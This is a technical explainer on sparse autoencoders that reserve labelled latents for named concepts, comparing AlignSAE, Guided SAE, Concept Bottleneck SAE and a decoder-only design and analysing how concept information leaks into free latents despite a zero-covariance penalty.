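# Separating task-specific from general-purpose latents in sparse autoencoders

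## Sparse autoencoders and the case for labelled latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one. It rewrites each activation as a long list of numbers, most of them zero on any given input. Each position in the list is a latent, and researchers hope that each latent will correspond to something a person can recognise, such as text in French or the striped belly of a bird. Ordinary SAEs learn their latents without labels. Since 2025, several groups have built SAEs that reserve some latents for concepts that people have named and annotated beforehand, and leave the rest to learn whatever else the activations contain. They usually aim to represent each named concept in its own latent and nowhere else. This aim combines several properties, and an SAE can have one without the others.

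### Activations and superposition

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a vector of numbers, the layer's activation. One might expect every neuron, meaning every coordinate of that vector, to stand for one property of the input. Some neurons do behave this way. In large language models, however, such clean neurons seem to be rare, and many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, offer an explanation. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if it gives each feature a direction in the activation space, instead of a neuron, and lets the directions overlap a little. They call this superposition. The activation is then a weighted sum,

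h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

where w₁ is the direction of the first feature and x₁ is how strongly that feature is present. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

Overlapping features interfere with each other, so when one is active, its neighbours look slightly active too. This interference is tolerable if features are rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to store five features in two dimensions and varied how often each feature was zero. When features were almost always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The networks were very small and used synthetic data, and they wrote that it was unclear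 how much of this carries over to real networks.

Here, a feature is a property that the network represents, and a concept is a property that people name. Some features may not match any concept, and vice versa.

### How a sparse autoencoder encodes and decodes

An SAE tries to undo superposition by giving the features more room. Its encoder maps the activation h to a much longer vector z, and its decoder maps z back to an approximation ĥ:

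z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. Each column of W_d is the decoder direction of one latent, the vector which that latent adds to the reconstruction, scaled by the latent's value. Training adjusts both matrices and both bias vectors to make the following loss small:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first part of the training loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' absolute values, weighted by a constant λ, which pushes most latents to zero. Some designs, such as the TopK SAE, keep only the K largest latents on each input instead of penalizing their size. *Position* (2025), a paper on using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, justifies sparsity on the grounds that a dataset may span a great many concepts while a single sentence or image contains few of them. An early demonstration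 on a language model, Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

In a small example, using an arrangement from the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), activations have two dimensions and the SAE has three latents. The three feature directions, w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), are 120 degrees apart. They are both the rows of W_e and the columns of W_d, and the biases are zero. If only the feature with direction w₂ is present, at strength 2, the activation is h = (−1, 1.73). Multiplying by W_e gives (−1, 2, −1), where the 2 is correct and the two −1s are interference. ReLU sets the −1s to zero, so z = (0, 2, 0), and the decoder returns 2w₂, which is exactly h. With λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.2, all of it from the sparsity term.

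If the features with directions w₁ and w₂ are both present at strength 2, the activation becomes (1, 1.73), the encoder gives z = (1, 1, 0), and the reconstruction is (0.5, 0.87), half the activation. The squared error is 1 and the loss rises to 1.2. If all three features are present equally, their contributions cancel and h is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no features present.

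The nonlinearity matters a lot here. Shi and colleagues also consider two independent yes-or-no features represented in a single dimension as h = f₁ − f₂. However rare the features are, the best linear readout explains half the variance of each. A ReLU readout explains about 99% when each feature is present on 1% of inputs. So a linear probe, a small linear classifier trained to predict a concept from activations, can score poorly on information that a nonlinear readout recovers almost perfectly.

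### Why a chosen concept may have no latent of its own

The loss above has terms only for reconstruction and sparsity. Any match between a latent and a concept that somebody cares about is therefore a by-product, and often there is no such match.

The concept often spreads over many latents. Shi and colleagues describe a case from GPT-2 small, an early language model, in which a two-valued property (which of two positions a name occupies in a sentence) was spread over at least ten latents. Each latent was active on a small set of prompts with no evident meaning, and the sets barely overlapped. Splitting a concept this way can lower the loss. In a synthetic test that the survey also reports, the data contained exactly two clusters, but a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025)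 measured the spread for six biographical relations, such as birth city and employer, in an unsupervised SAE on GPT-2. By an entropy-based count, each relation occupied hundreds to thousands of latents.

Conversely, several concepts sometimes share one latent. A dictionary that is too narrow can lower its reconstruction error by merging correlated features, an effect known as hedging. The sparsity term can also favour merging, because one latent for "red triangle" incurs a smaller penalty than separate latents for "red" and "triangle".

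The SAE may also have no latent for the concept. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on the image encoder of CLIP, a model that relates pictures to text. They used an existing tool to assign each latent the best-fitting term from a given vocabulary, then counted how many terms were assigned to at least one latent. Coverage was 96.3% on a standard set of 1,197 simple visual concepts, but 72.8% and 55.3% on two larger sets related to ImageNet, the image collection they had trained the SAE on. The larger of these sets has 7,827 concepts, so the SAE had enough latents to cover them. Some concepts may only appear to be missing, because each latent gets one term even when several near-synonyms fit it, but that seems unlikely to account for gaps of 27 to 45%.

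Kulkarni and colleagues also tested how useful the latents that the SAE did learn are. They scored each one for interpretability (how well its assigned term fits the images that activate it) and for steerability. To measure steerability, they fixed the latent at a set value while a vision-language model described a blank white image in one word, then compared that word with the latent's term. Of all latents, 36.26% were below average on both scores and only 18.84% were above average on both. A further 19.87% were above average only on interpretability, and 25.03% only on steerability. Because the cut-offs are averages, a latent that falls below both may still be useful. Perhaps more importantly, the two scores are only weakly connected. Of the more interpretable latents, 49% are also above average in steerability, against 41% of the less interpretable ones, so knowing that a latent has a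 clear meaning is little help in predicting whether it can be used to change what the model does.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when it compared latents with human-labelled attributes of bird photographs and objects in everyday scenes. Across four SAE designs, groups of up to three latents matched an attribute better than the best single latent did, but much less closely than a linear probe on the original embeddings. The information was therefore available to the SAE, but individual latents and small groups of them captured only part of it.

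They then edited images to change exactly one attribute, such as turning a plain breast pattern into a spotted one, and checked whether the matched latents switched on or off correctly. For TopK SAEs on the bird images, the match with the annotations improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, but the response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. A latent can correlate with an attribute because it responds to the background or to other attributes that often appear alongside it, without responding to the attribute itself.

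### The divided code

One response is to stop hoping that the concept turns up and to assign it a place. The SAE's code then has two parts,

z = [slots; free latents]

where each concept slot is a latent that belongs to one labelled concept and learns from those labels, and the free latents learn from reconstruction and sparsity alone. In AlignSAE, Yang and colleagues used six slots beside 10,000 free latents for their six biographical relations, and 20 slots beside 100,000 free latents in a larger experiment. The labels give each concept a fixed address. Someone who wants to inspect or change "birth city" knows before training which latent to look at, and need not search through thousands of candidates afterwards.

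Keeping only the slots would ruin the reconstruction, although it would be simpler. Six slots can contribute at most six directions to ĥ, so the reconstruction would lose anything in the activation outside the space they span. Kulkarni and colleagues found that reconstruction suffered even when they deleted only the latents with the worst scores for interpretability and steerability. The free latents could also reveal concepts that nobody thought to label.

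The same reasoning appeared earlier in image classification. Concept-residual models predict a set of labelled concepts and pass them to a final classifier, along with an unlabelled vector, the residual, that can carry anything the concepts leave out. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola et al., 2023) illustrates why the residual is needed with CIFAR-100, an image dataset whose 100 classes fall into 20 groups of five. If the labelled concepts are the groups, predicting them perfectly still leaves five possible classes and an accuracy of 20%, so the residual has to supply the rest. But the residual can also encode the concepts themselves, and the classifier may then use that copy instead of the labelled concepts.

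A divided SAE has the same weakness, and its basic loss does nothing to prevent it. Suppose a concept contributes 2 units along some direction of unit length. The slot can supply both units, or the slot and a free latent with the same decoder direction can supply one each. The reconstruction is identical, and the sparsity term is 2λ in both cases. In the shared arrangement, the slot still switches on exactly when the concept is present, so its activation pattern looks perfect, but setting it to zero removes only half of the concept. (This problem is specific to the absolute-value penalty. A limit on the number of active latents would favour using the slot alone.) Designers who want to keep the two groups apart therefore add another term to the loss.

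### What "separate" can mean

Calling the slots and the free latents separate can mean any of three things. Binding means each concept reliably activates its own slot more than the other slots. Freedom from leakage means the free latents carry no information about the concept. Control means changing the slot alone changes the model's behaviour to match.

The shared arrangement just described has binding but is not free from leakage. Yang and colleagues tested binding and control by retraining their SAE with one part of the loss removed at a time. They measured binding as the share of questions on which the correct slot was the most active one, with chance at about 0.167. To measure control, they added the decoder direction of a different slot, multiplied by a strength α, to the model's activation. They counted a swap as successful if the model then answered that slot's question correctly,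 for example by giving the person's university when asked for a birth date. With the full loss, the SAE reached 0.912 for binding on unfamiliar question wordings and 0.847 for swaps, at α = 2. Without the term that decorrelates slots from free latents, binding was still 0.689, but swaps succeeded only 0.046 of the time even at the best strength. Yang and colleagues attribute this to leakage, which is plausible, but the comparison does not measure what the free latents contain.

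Removing a different term, which trains the slots to predict the answer to the question, left binding near chance at 0.172, but swaps still succeeded 0.720 of the time. Swaps can succeed without binding because the two measurements use different halves of the SAE. Binding depends on the encoder, which computes the slot's activation. The swap uses only the slot's decoder direction, which can work even if the encoder activates the slot on the wrong inputs. These swaps required α = 100, fifty times the strength that the complete version needed, so the control was much cruder.

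Freedom from leakage can also hold without binding or control. If an encoder sent all evidence about six concepts into the six slots but scrambled it among them, the free latents would carry none of that evidence, but binding would fail. A slot that holds the only copy of a concept also gives no control if the model does not use that information. Shi and colleagues note that even randomly initialised networks make many properties of their inputs linearly readable, so being able to read a property out of a network is no evidence that the network relies on it.

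Leakage can also run in either direction, as Zabounidis and colleagues allowed in their definition. Leakage into free latents is information about a labelled concept that is recoverable from those latents. Leakage into slots is information in a slot's activation beyond the concept the slot is named for. A slot can carry this extra information because its activation is a continuous number, while its label is only yes or no. For example, a slot that takes the value 1.3 on some inputs and 1.7 on others can correctly indicate its concept on all of them while the difference encodes something else.

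*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines leakage for concept representations in general using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A concept's representation leaks if it carries more information about a different concept, or about the final task, than the concept's own true label does. The definition uses the true label as a baseline because concepts overlap. A black animal is also dark in colour, for example, so a representation of "black" that reveals no more than this does not leak.

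The definition of leakage into free latents given above makes no such allowance. Suppose "reptile" has a slot and "scales" does not. A free latent that responds to scales then carries information about reptiles, even though it copies nothing from the slot and may be necessary for reconstruction. Requiring the free latents to hold no information about a concept is therefore stricter than forbidding a second copy of it, because it also rules out unlabelled properties that tend to occur with the concept.

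## How a labelled concept is tied to its own latent

One way to tie a labelled concept to its own latent, or slot, is to add a loss term that compares the slot's activation with the label, as in AlignSAE, Guided SAE and the Concept Bottleneck SAE. A recent decoder-only design instead uses the labels beforehand to fix which latents can be active on which inputs. The extra loss term can make a slot respond to its concept, but it depends only on the slots, so any separation between the slots and the free latents has to come from another part of the design.

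### AlignSAE: slots that compete for one label

Yang and colleagues built AlignSAE on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. They first trained the model on invented biographies of 1,000 people until it could answer questions such as where a person was born, and then froze it. The SAE's input is the model's activation at the last token of each question, a vector of 768 numbers recorded just before the model begins its answer. The label is the relation the question asks about, such as birth city.

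Training has two stages. For 100 epochs, or passes through the data, the SAE learns without labels. For the next 500 it minimizes

L = L_rec + 0.001 L_sparse + L_align + 0.5 L_value + 0.01 L_⊥

L_rec is the squared reconstruction error, averaged over the 768 coordinates, and L_sparse is the average absolute value of the free latents. L_⊥ is the cross-covariance penalty, the sum of the squared covariances between every slot and every free latent over a batch of inputs. The covariance of two latents is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and it is zero when they are uncorrelated. L_⊥ is the only one of these terms intended to keep slots and free latents apart. L_align and L_value use the labels. Yang and colleagues mostly used default weights and did not tune them to improve results.

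L_align treats the slots as competing answers to a multiple-choice question. If s₁ to s₆ are the activations of the six slots and r is the correct relation, then

L_align = −log [exp(s_r) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s₆))]

The fraction, called the softmax, converts the six activations into probabilities that sum to one. If the correct slot has the value 2 and the others are zero, its probability is 0.60 and the loss is 0.52. At a value of 5, the probability is 0.97 and the loss is 0.03. Only the differences between slots matter, so a value of 12 for the correct slot and 10 for each of the others also gives a loss of 0.52. L_align can therefore make the correct slot the most active without making the others inactive.

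The softmax also assumes that each input has exactly one concept. This fits the biographical questions, but the larger experiment uses questions such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?", which involve two relations. Yang and colleagues supervised each step of the answer separately, so that each step had only one label. The slot for "mentor" should be the most active while the model outputs the mentor's name, and the slot for "classmate" while it outputs the classmate's.

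L_value is meant to make a slot's activation carry information about the answer as well as the type of question. Each relation has a value head, a small two-layer network whose only input is the activation of that relation's slot. For a birth-city question, the birth-city head uses this activation to predict the first token of the city's name. L_value is the cross-entropy of that prediction, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the head gives to the correct token. The heads are needed only during training.

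This term is designed to put extra information into the slots. The slot's label is only "birth city", but L_value falls if the slot takes different values for people born in Chicago and people born in New York. That is leakage into slots by the definition given earlier. Yang and colleagues write that the value heads "provide a sufficiency guarantee", which seems too strong. They report a value loss of 3.41 for the two-stage training, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 30 for the correct token, so a single number apparently identifies the answer rather poorly.

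L_align and L_value train only the encoder, so only the reconstruction error trains a slot's decoder direction. Training does not directly test whether adding that direction to the activation changes the model's answer.

### Where the accounts of AlignSAE differ

The formulas above follow the paper's appendix. The main text describes the training differently in several places, and some of these differences are relevant to leakage.

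In the main text, a single value head predicts the answer from all the slots together. The activations of the other slots could then help to identify a birth city, so the loss would no longer tie that information to the birth-city slot. The appendix version avoids this because each head receives only its own slot.

The sparsity term also differs between the main text, which applies it to all latents, and the appendix, which applies it only to the free ones. As shown earlier, a penalty on all latents is the same whether the slot carries a concept alone or shares it with a free latent. A penalty on only the free latents is zero when the slot carries the concept alone, so the appendix version favours separation, but very weakly. One unit of free-latent activation adds one ten-millionth to the loss after averaging over 10,000 free latents and multiplying by 0.001.

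The two accounts also give different schedules. In the main text, the first stage uses reconstruction and sparsity, and the cross-covariance penalty comes in after the label losses have gained strength. In the appendix, the first stage uses only reconstruction, and all the other terms begin together at the start of the second stage.

The appendix also mentions six loss components but gives a formula with five. The sixth is probably the sum of squared covariances between different free latents. Yang and colleagues say they used this quantity to check for redundancy and did not train on it, but their reported total losses add up only if it is included with a weight of 0.01. For the two-stage training, the five listed terms sum to 1.812 and the reported total is 1.859. The difference, about 0.048, is 0.01 times the covariance score of 4.76. The same calculation works for a run without the first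 stage, where the five terms sum to 1.766, the score is 157.80 and the total is 3.344. They may have recorded the term in the total without training on it, so anyone reproducing the method should check the code.

This affects the case for the two-stage schedule. Yang and colleagues report that skipping the first stage raises the total loss by about 80%, but the five listed terms alone would give a slightly lower total. The first stage improved reconstruction and made the free latents much less redundant. It did not improve binding, which was 95.4% on held-out questions with the first stage and 97.0% without it.

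### Guided SAE: a separate label for each slot

A softmax does not suit concepts that can occur together or be absent altogether. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, give each slot its own yes-or-no label instead. Their Guided SAE takes activations from Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta. It has 24,576 latents and keeps the 2,048 largest on each token. A sigmoid function then maps their values into the range from 0 to 1, which makes a slot's activation f directly comparable with a label y of 0 or 1. (Taken literally, the published formula would also turn the zeros of the discarded latents into 0.5, so presumably the sigmoid applies only to the latents that survive the selection.)

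The training loss is the reconstruction error, divided by the size of the activation, plus a conditioning loss with equal weight. The conditioning loss averages the following quantity over the slots:

−[y log f + (1 − y) log(1 − f)]

A slot with the value 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss if its concept is present and 2.30 if it is absent. Unlike the softmax, this loss depends on the level of each slot separately, so several slots can be fully active on the same token, or none at all.

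Härle and colleagues trained SAEs for toxic language, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information, such as names and phone numbers. The private-information dataset has a label for each word. If a dataset labels only whole passages, every token in a toxic passage counts as toxic, including words like "the". The researchers expect such words to average out over a large training set, since harmless passages contain them too.

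No loss term keeps the remaining latents from also encoding the labelled concept. Härle and colleagues describe the conditioning loss as enforcing an isolated representation, but the remaining latents are trained only to reconstruct the activation, as in an ordinary SAE. In their discussion of limitations, they suggest that future work could add a loss that decorrelates latents or minimizes the mutual information between them.

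The results are consistent with this. For all 26 concepts, the latent that best separated positive from negative examples was the assigned slot. Used alone, it classified examples with an average accuracy of 0.86, against 0.70 for the best latent of an ordinary SAE and 0.5 for guessing. Härle and colleagues then removed the slot and looked for the best latent among the rest. The published scores make it possible to work out how accurate that latent was:

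| Concept | Guided SAE, slot | Guided SAE, best latent after removing the slot | Ordinary SAE, best latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.78 | about 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Shakespearean style | 0.89 | about 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Private information (average) | 0.91 | about 0.72 | 0.71 |

In each case, the best remaining latent is about as informative as the best latent of an SAE trained without labels. Supervision added one good latent for the concept and seems to have left the others much as they would have been without it. For private information, the best remaining latent could be another slot, since slots for related concepts, such as given name and last name, respond weakly to each other's labels.

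Some of these remaining latents represent parts of the concept. The best latent for toxicity after the slot responds to derogatory terms, and another informative one for Shakespearean style responds to words like "shall". They may be necessary for reconstruction, like the free latent for scales in the earlier reptile example. The Guided SAE averaged 0.52 on a summary score of how fully one latent alone represents a concept, compared with 0.27 for the ordinary SAE, so the concepts became more concentrated but were still not isolated in single latents.

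Härle and colleagues also steered the language model by adding a slot's decoder direction to its activations or subtracting it. They scored the results by averaging how well steering changed the text with the quality of the language. The Guided SAE scored higher than the ordinary SAE on reducing toxicity (0.98 against 0.95), Shakespearean style (0.72 against 0.64) and privacy (0.53 against 0.47). The toxicity gain is hard to interpret because the score includes language quality and the model already scored 0.89 without steering.

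Supervision can also be added after an SAE has been trained. Härle and colleagues took an SAE trained without labels on 8.5 billion tokens and fine-tuned it with the conditioning loss on a few million more. The accuracy of the best single latent rose from 0.81 to 0.86 for Shakespearean style, from 0.79 to 0.83 for toxicity and from 0.64 to 0.76 for private information. They describe the SAE's general performance as comparable before and after. This is fair for style and toxicity, where a standard score for how well the language model works with reconstructed activations fell from 0.991 to about 0.977. For private information the score fell to 0.897, a more noticeable drop.

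### Concept Bottleneck SAE: new slots beside frozen latents

Fine-tuning can change every latent in the SAE, including those that already worked well. Kulkarni and colleagues avoid this by freezing the latents they want to keep and training new slots beside them. They start from the SAE with 65,536 latents described earlier and delete the latents with the lowest sum of interpretability and steerability scores, keeping 30,000 in the main experiments.

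The new block has one slot for each concept on a list. Its encoder computes the slots' values c from the whole activation h, and its decoder D adds to what the retained latents reconstruct:

ĥ = (reconstruction from retained latents) + D · top5(c)

The function top5 keeps the five largest slot values and sets the rest to zero. The labels come from a small version of CLIP, which scores each training image against the names on the concept list. These scores serve as the targets. This avoids manual annotation and allows any list of concepts, but the slots may learn CLIP's mistakes.

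Kulkarni and colleagues train the block with three losses:

- The reconstruction error trains both the new encoder and the new decoder.
- An interpretability loss compares the slots' values with CLIP's scores, and trains only the encoder.
- A steerability loss feeds the reconstruction ĥ back into the new encoder and compares the resulting slot values with the same scores. It trains only the decoder.

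The steerability loss has no counterpart in AlignSAE or the Guided SAE, whose decoders learn from reconstruction alone. It trains a slot's decoder direction to produce an activation in which the encoder can detect the concept. This makes the direction more likely to be useful for steering, although the loss does not involve the model being steered. In an ablation, the loss raised steerability by 2.9%. The three losses do not need to be weighted against each other, because training alternates between them with a separate optimizer for each.

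To avoid overlap, Kulkarni and colleagues give slots only to concepts that the retained latents lack, whereas AlignSAE uses a penalty. If the naming tool has already assigned "lake" to a retained latent, "lake" gets no new slot. This rule prevents obvious duplicates, but it relies on comparing names, and each latent has only one. A concept spread over several retained latents with other names would count as missing and receive a slot, even though those latents still carry it.

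Freezing the retained latents prevents them from learning to copy a new slot, but also from giving up information they already carry. Because their contribution to ĥ is fixed, the reconstruction error trains the new block to supply what they leave out and discourages it from duplicating what they already contribute. However, the new encoder takes the whole activation as input, and the interpretability loss trains it to use any evidence for the concept. A slot's activation can therefore correlate strongly with those of retained latents, and no loss term measures or penalizes this correlation.

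Averaged over three downstream models, Kulkarni and colleagues report gains of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability over the original SAE. For one of the models, the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5, they also give separate scores for each group of latents:

| Group of latents | Interpretability | Steerability (blank-image test) |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE, all latents | 0.154 | 0.203 |
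| Discarded | 0.084 | 0.162 |
| Retained | 0.238 | 0.252 |
| New slots | 0.323 | 0.219 |
| Concept Bottleneck SAE, all latents | 0.244 | 0.250 |

The new slots are the most interpretable group, but the retained latents are more steerable, so the overall gain in steerability comes from deleting weak latents. The slots slightly lower the average. Most of the gain in average interpretability also comes from the deletion, since the retained latents alone score 0.238. The slots' interpretability score may be somewhat too high, because one CLIP model supplied their training targets and a larger one helped score them. The slots clearly add coverage of concepts that had no latent before.

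### A decoder-only design without free latents

El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, use labels to set which latents are active. Their data are prompt embeddings, vectors of about 1.3 million coordinates that the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 computes from text prompts. For about 1,500 prompts, they list the concepts present, such as blond hair, sitting or holding a gun. Each concept has its own block of ten latents, which is all zeros for prompts without the concept and takes the same ten learned values for every prompt with it.

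The design has no encoder and no sparsity penalty, because the labels already determine which latents are zero. Training adjusts the blocks' values and the decoder to minimize only the reconstruction error.

There is no free capacity, and the formula shows how restrictive this is. Since a block's values never vary, the decoder always turns the block for concept k into the same vector, u_k. The reconstruction of a prompt with blond hair, blue eyes and a gun is therefore

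ĥ = u_blond + u_blue + u_gun

This is a linear regression of the embeddings on yes-or-no labels, without a constant term. Ten latents per concept can fit only what one latent could. In the decoder-only version, larger blocks could therefore at most change how training proceeds, although El Harzli and colleagues suggest them as a way to separate concepts more finely.

Two prompts with the same listed concepts get the same reconstruction, even if they differ in other ways. Unlabelled content can't leak into free latents, so it is either absorbed by the concept vectors or lost. The published example prompts all describe a girl looking in front of her. If the training prompts do too, and no listed concept stands for this, the concept vectors must jointly represent it. Deleting the gun concept may then also remove some of the information about the girl.

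Replacing one concept with another is safer than removing it. Suppose every prompt names one hair colour and one eye colour, as the published examples do. Adding any vector to all the hair-colour vectors and subtracting the same vector from all the eye-colour vectors would then leave every reconstruction unchanged. It would also leave the edit from brown hair to blond unchanged, because that edit uses only the difference between two hair-colour vectors. But the result of removing hair colour altogether would depend on how training happened to divide the shared content between the two sets of vectors.

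El Harzli and colleagues mainly tested this safer kind of edit. They replaced brown hair with blond in prompts for blue-eyed characters, in settings where the training data had no character with both blond hair and blue eyes. The hair colour was correct in all of the more than 50 images they inspected. They note that hair colour may be an easy case, and that edits sometimes changed other parts of the image. They also removed or inserted objects in a few examples, with apparent success, but they give no success rate for these edits.

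The labels switch the blocks on and off, so each concept is perfectly tied to its own block by construction. For the same reason, the model cannot detect a concept in a new input. El Harzli and colleagues describe, but did not train, a variant with an encoder. It would allow a block's values to differ between inputs, so larger blocks could improve the fit. But it multiplies the encoder's output by the same pattern of zeros and ones, so someone would still have to know which concepts are present before encoding an input.

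Of the four designs, only AlignSAE has a loss term meant to keep slots and free latents apart.

| Design | Latents that see labels | When supervision starts | Free latents | What enforces separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignSAE | 6 or 20 slots, with one correct slot per input | After 100 epochs without labels | 10,000 or 100,000 | Cross-covariance penalty |
| Guided SAE | One slot per concept, each with its own yes-or-no label | From the start, or when fine-tuning a trained SAE | All the others | Nothing |
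| Concept Bottleneck SAE | Newly added slots, with CLIP's scores as labels | After training and pruning an ordinary SAE | 30,000, frozen | No loss term; the concept list omits concepts that retained latents already have |
| Decoder-only supervised SAE | All latents, in blocks of ten per concept | From the start | None | Nothing to separate |

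## Why zero covariance does not rule out shared information

The cross-covariance penalty sums the squared covariances between every slot and every free latent, so it is zero only when no slot is correlated with any free latent. Yang and colleagues describe it as enforcing "statistical independence" between the two groups, which would mean that the free latents don't help at all in predicting the slots. Zero covariance is a weaker condition that still provides a useful guarantee, but a trained SAE only partly meets the requirements for that guarantee.

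### What zero covariance guarantees

The guarantee comes from research on concept erasure, which edits a model's activations to remove information about a chosen concept, such as a person's gender. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, consider labels in one-hot form, where y_j is 1 if an input belongs to class j and 0 otherwise, and each input belongs to exactly one class. Applied to a vector f of free latents, their theorem says that these three statements are equivalent:

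- Every free latent has zero covariance with every y_j.
- The mean of f is the same in every class.
- No linear predictor b + Wf has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss.

The last property is called linear guardedness. A loss is convex if the loss of an averaged prediction is never more than the average of the individual predictions' losses. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual losses for training a linear probe, are both convex.

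The proof is short. The covariance between a free latent f_i and a label y_j is

Cov(f_i, y_j) = P(class j) × (mean of f_i in class j − overall mean of f_i)

Every class has a positive probability, so the covariance is zero exactly when the two means are equal.

Equal class means then imply guardedness. Within class j, a linear predictor's average prediction is b + W × (the mean of f in that class). Because the loss is convex, the predictor's average loss in the class is at least the loss of this average prediction. If all classes have the same mean, the average prediction is the same in every class, so the linear predictor can't do better than always guessing that constant.

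For the converse, suppose no linear predictor has a lower cross-entropy than the best constant guess, which gives each class its base rate. Then no small change to the weights from W = 0 can reduce the loss, so the slope of the loss there is zero. The slope with respect to the weight that connects f_i to class j is −Cov(f_i, y_j), so every covariance is zero.

The theorem covers predictors that combine thousands of free latents, even though each covariance involves only one free latent. If every free latent had exactly zero covariance with the labels, training a linear probe on the free latents would be unnecessary, because its lowest possible loss would already be known.

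### The penalty uses slots where the theorem uses labels

The penalty in AlignSAE measures the covariance between free latents and the slots' activations, and does not use the labels. If a slot takes one value whenever its concept is present and another whenever it is absent, a free latent that has zero covariance with the slot is also uncorrelated with the slot's label. Otherwise, the latent can have zero covariance with the slot and still be correlated with the label.

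For example, suppose half of all questions ask about a birth city. The birth-city slot is 0 on the other questions, and on the birth-city questions it is 1 half the time and 3 half the time. A free latent is 4 when the slot is 1, and 0 otherwise. The slot, the latent and their product all average 1, so the covariance between the slot and the latent is zero. But the latent is active only on birth-city questions, so someone who guessed "birth city" when it was active and "not birth city" otherwise would be right 75% of the time. The covariance misses this because the latent is active only when the slot equals its mean of 1, and such inputs add nothing to the covariance, whatever the latent's value.

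AlignSAE encourages this kind of variation because its value loss is lower when a slot takes different values for different answers. In general, if a slot has correlation ρ with its label, a free latent with zero covariance with the slot can still have a correlation of up to √(1 − ρ²) with the label. In the example, ρ is 0.82 and the free latent reaches the limit of 0.58. Even with ρ = 0.95, the limit is 0.31.

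The original version of the penalty was closer to the theorem. *Discovering Hidden Factors of Variation in Deep Networks* (Cheung, Bansal and colleagues, 2014) introduced it for autoencoders that separate the class of an image from its other properties. The paper computed the penalty on the outputs of a softmax classifier, which are close to 0 or 1 when the classifier is confident. The remaining gap depends on how often the classifier is right, which was above 98% of the time on handwritten digits but between 69% and 84% on facial expressions.

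Cheung and colleagues write that the penalty prevents variation in the expression label from "leaking" into the other latents. Without it, replacing the label barely changed the generated face, because hundreds of other latents carried the expression. Adding the penalty made the face take on the new expression. This is good evidence that the penalty made the decoder rely on the labelled outputs, but it doesn't show how much information about the original expression remained in the other latents.

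The requirement that each input has exactly one class also matters, because when concepts can occur together, the theorem applies to each yes-or-no label separately but not to their combinations. For example, a free latent that has zero covariance with "red" and with "triangle" can still be correlated with "red triangle".

Finally, the penalty has to reach zero. In AlignSAE it was 0.376 after the two-stage training and 0.533 without the first stage. The penalty is a total over 60,000 pairs, each consisting of a slot and a free latent. If all pairs contributed equally to the total of 0.376, each covariance would be about 0.0025, but a single pair with a covariance of 0.61 would give the same total. The total alone can't distinguish these cases, even before allowing for noise from small batches and for the scale of the latents.

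### A latent that balances frequency against strength

Now suppose that the slot matches its label perfectly and the penalty is exactly zero. A free latent can still carry information about the concept. Take two equally common concepts, A and B, and a free latent with these values:

| Value of the free latent | Probability under A | Probability under B | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | B |
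| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| 5 | 0 | 0.1 | B |

The latent's mean is 0.5 under both concepts, because 0.5 × 1 = 0.1 × 5. Its covariance with the label is therefore zero, as it would be if the two were independent. But the best guess of the concept from the latent's value is right for half of the A inputs and all of the B inputs, or 75% overall. The latent provides about 0.34 of the 1 bit of information needed to determine the concept.

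With enough data, a linear probe trained by cross-entropy on this latent would learn to output a probability of 0.5 for every input. But the rule "guess A if the value is above 0.5", which is also linear apart from its final threshold, is right 70% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem because accuracy is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, with ties counting as half. Equal class means do not force AUROC to be 0.5, and it is 0.675 for the latent in the table. So even a linear score can help tell the concepts apart when the covariance is zero.

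A sparse, non-negative latent can plausibly have zero covariance with a yes-or-no label and still carry information about it. The latent's mean is the share of inputs on which it is active, multiplied by its average value when active. Zero covariance only requires this product to be the same with and without the concept. For example, the latent could be active often but weakly with the concept, and rarely but strongly without it. SAE latents do not fit either of two cases in which zero covariance would imply independence. If a latent could only be 0 or 1, equal means would imply equal frequencies, so it would be independent of the label. The slot and the free latent would also be independent if they had zero covariance and were jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of the two follows a bell curve.

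Training may push latents toward zero covariance with a slot while they still share information with it. When a free latent is positively correlated with a slot, the penalty's gradient lowers the latent's activation on inputs where the slot is above its mean and raises it where the slot is below. Since ReLU has zero slope for inactive latents, this gradient comes only from inputs on which the latent is already active. The easiest way to reduce the penalty may be to change how strongly the latent activates, with little change to which inputs activate it.

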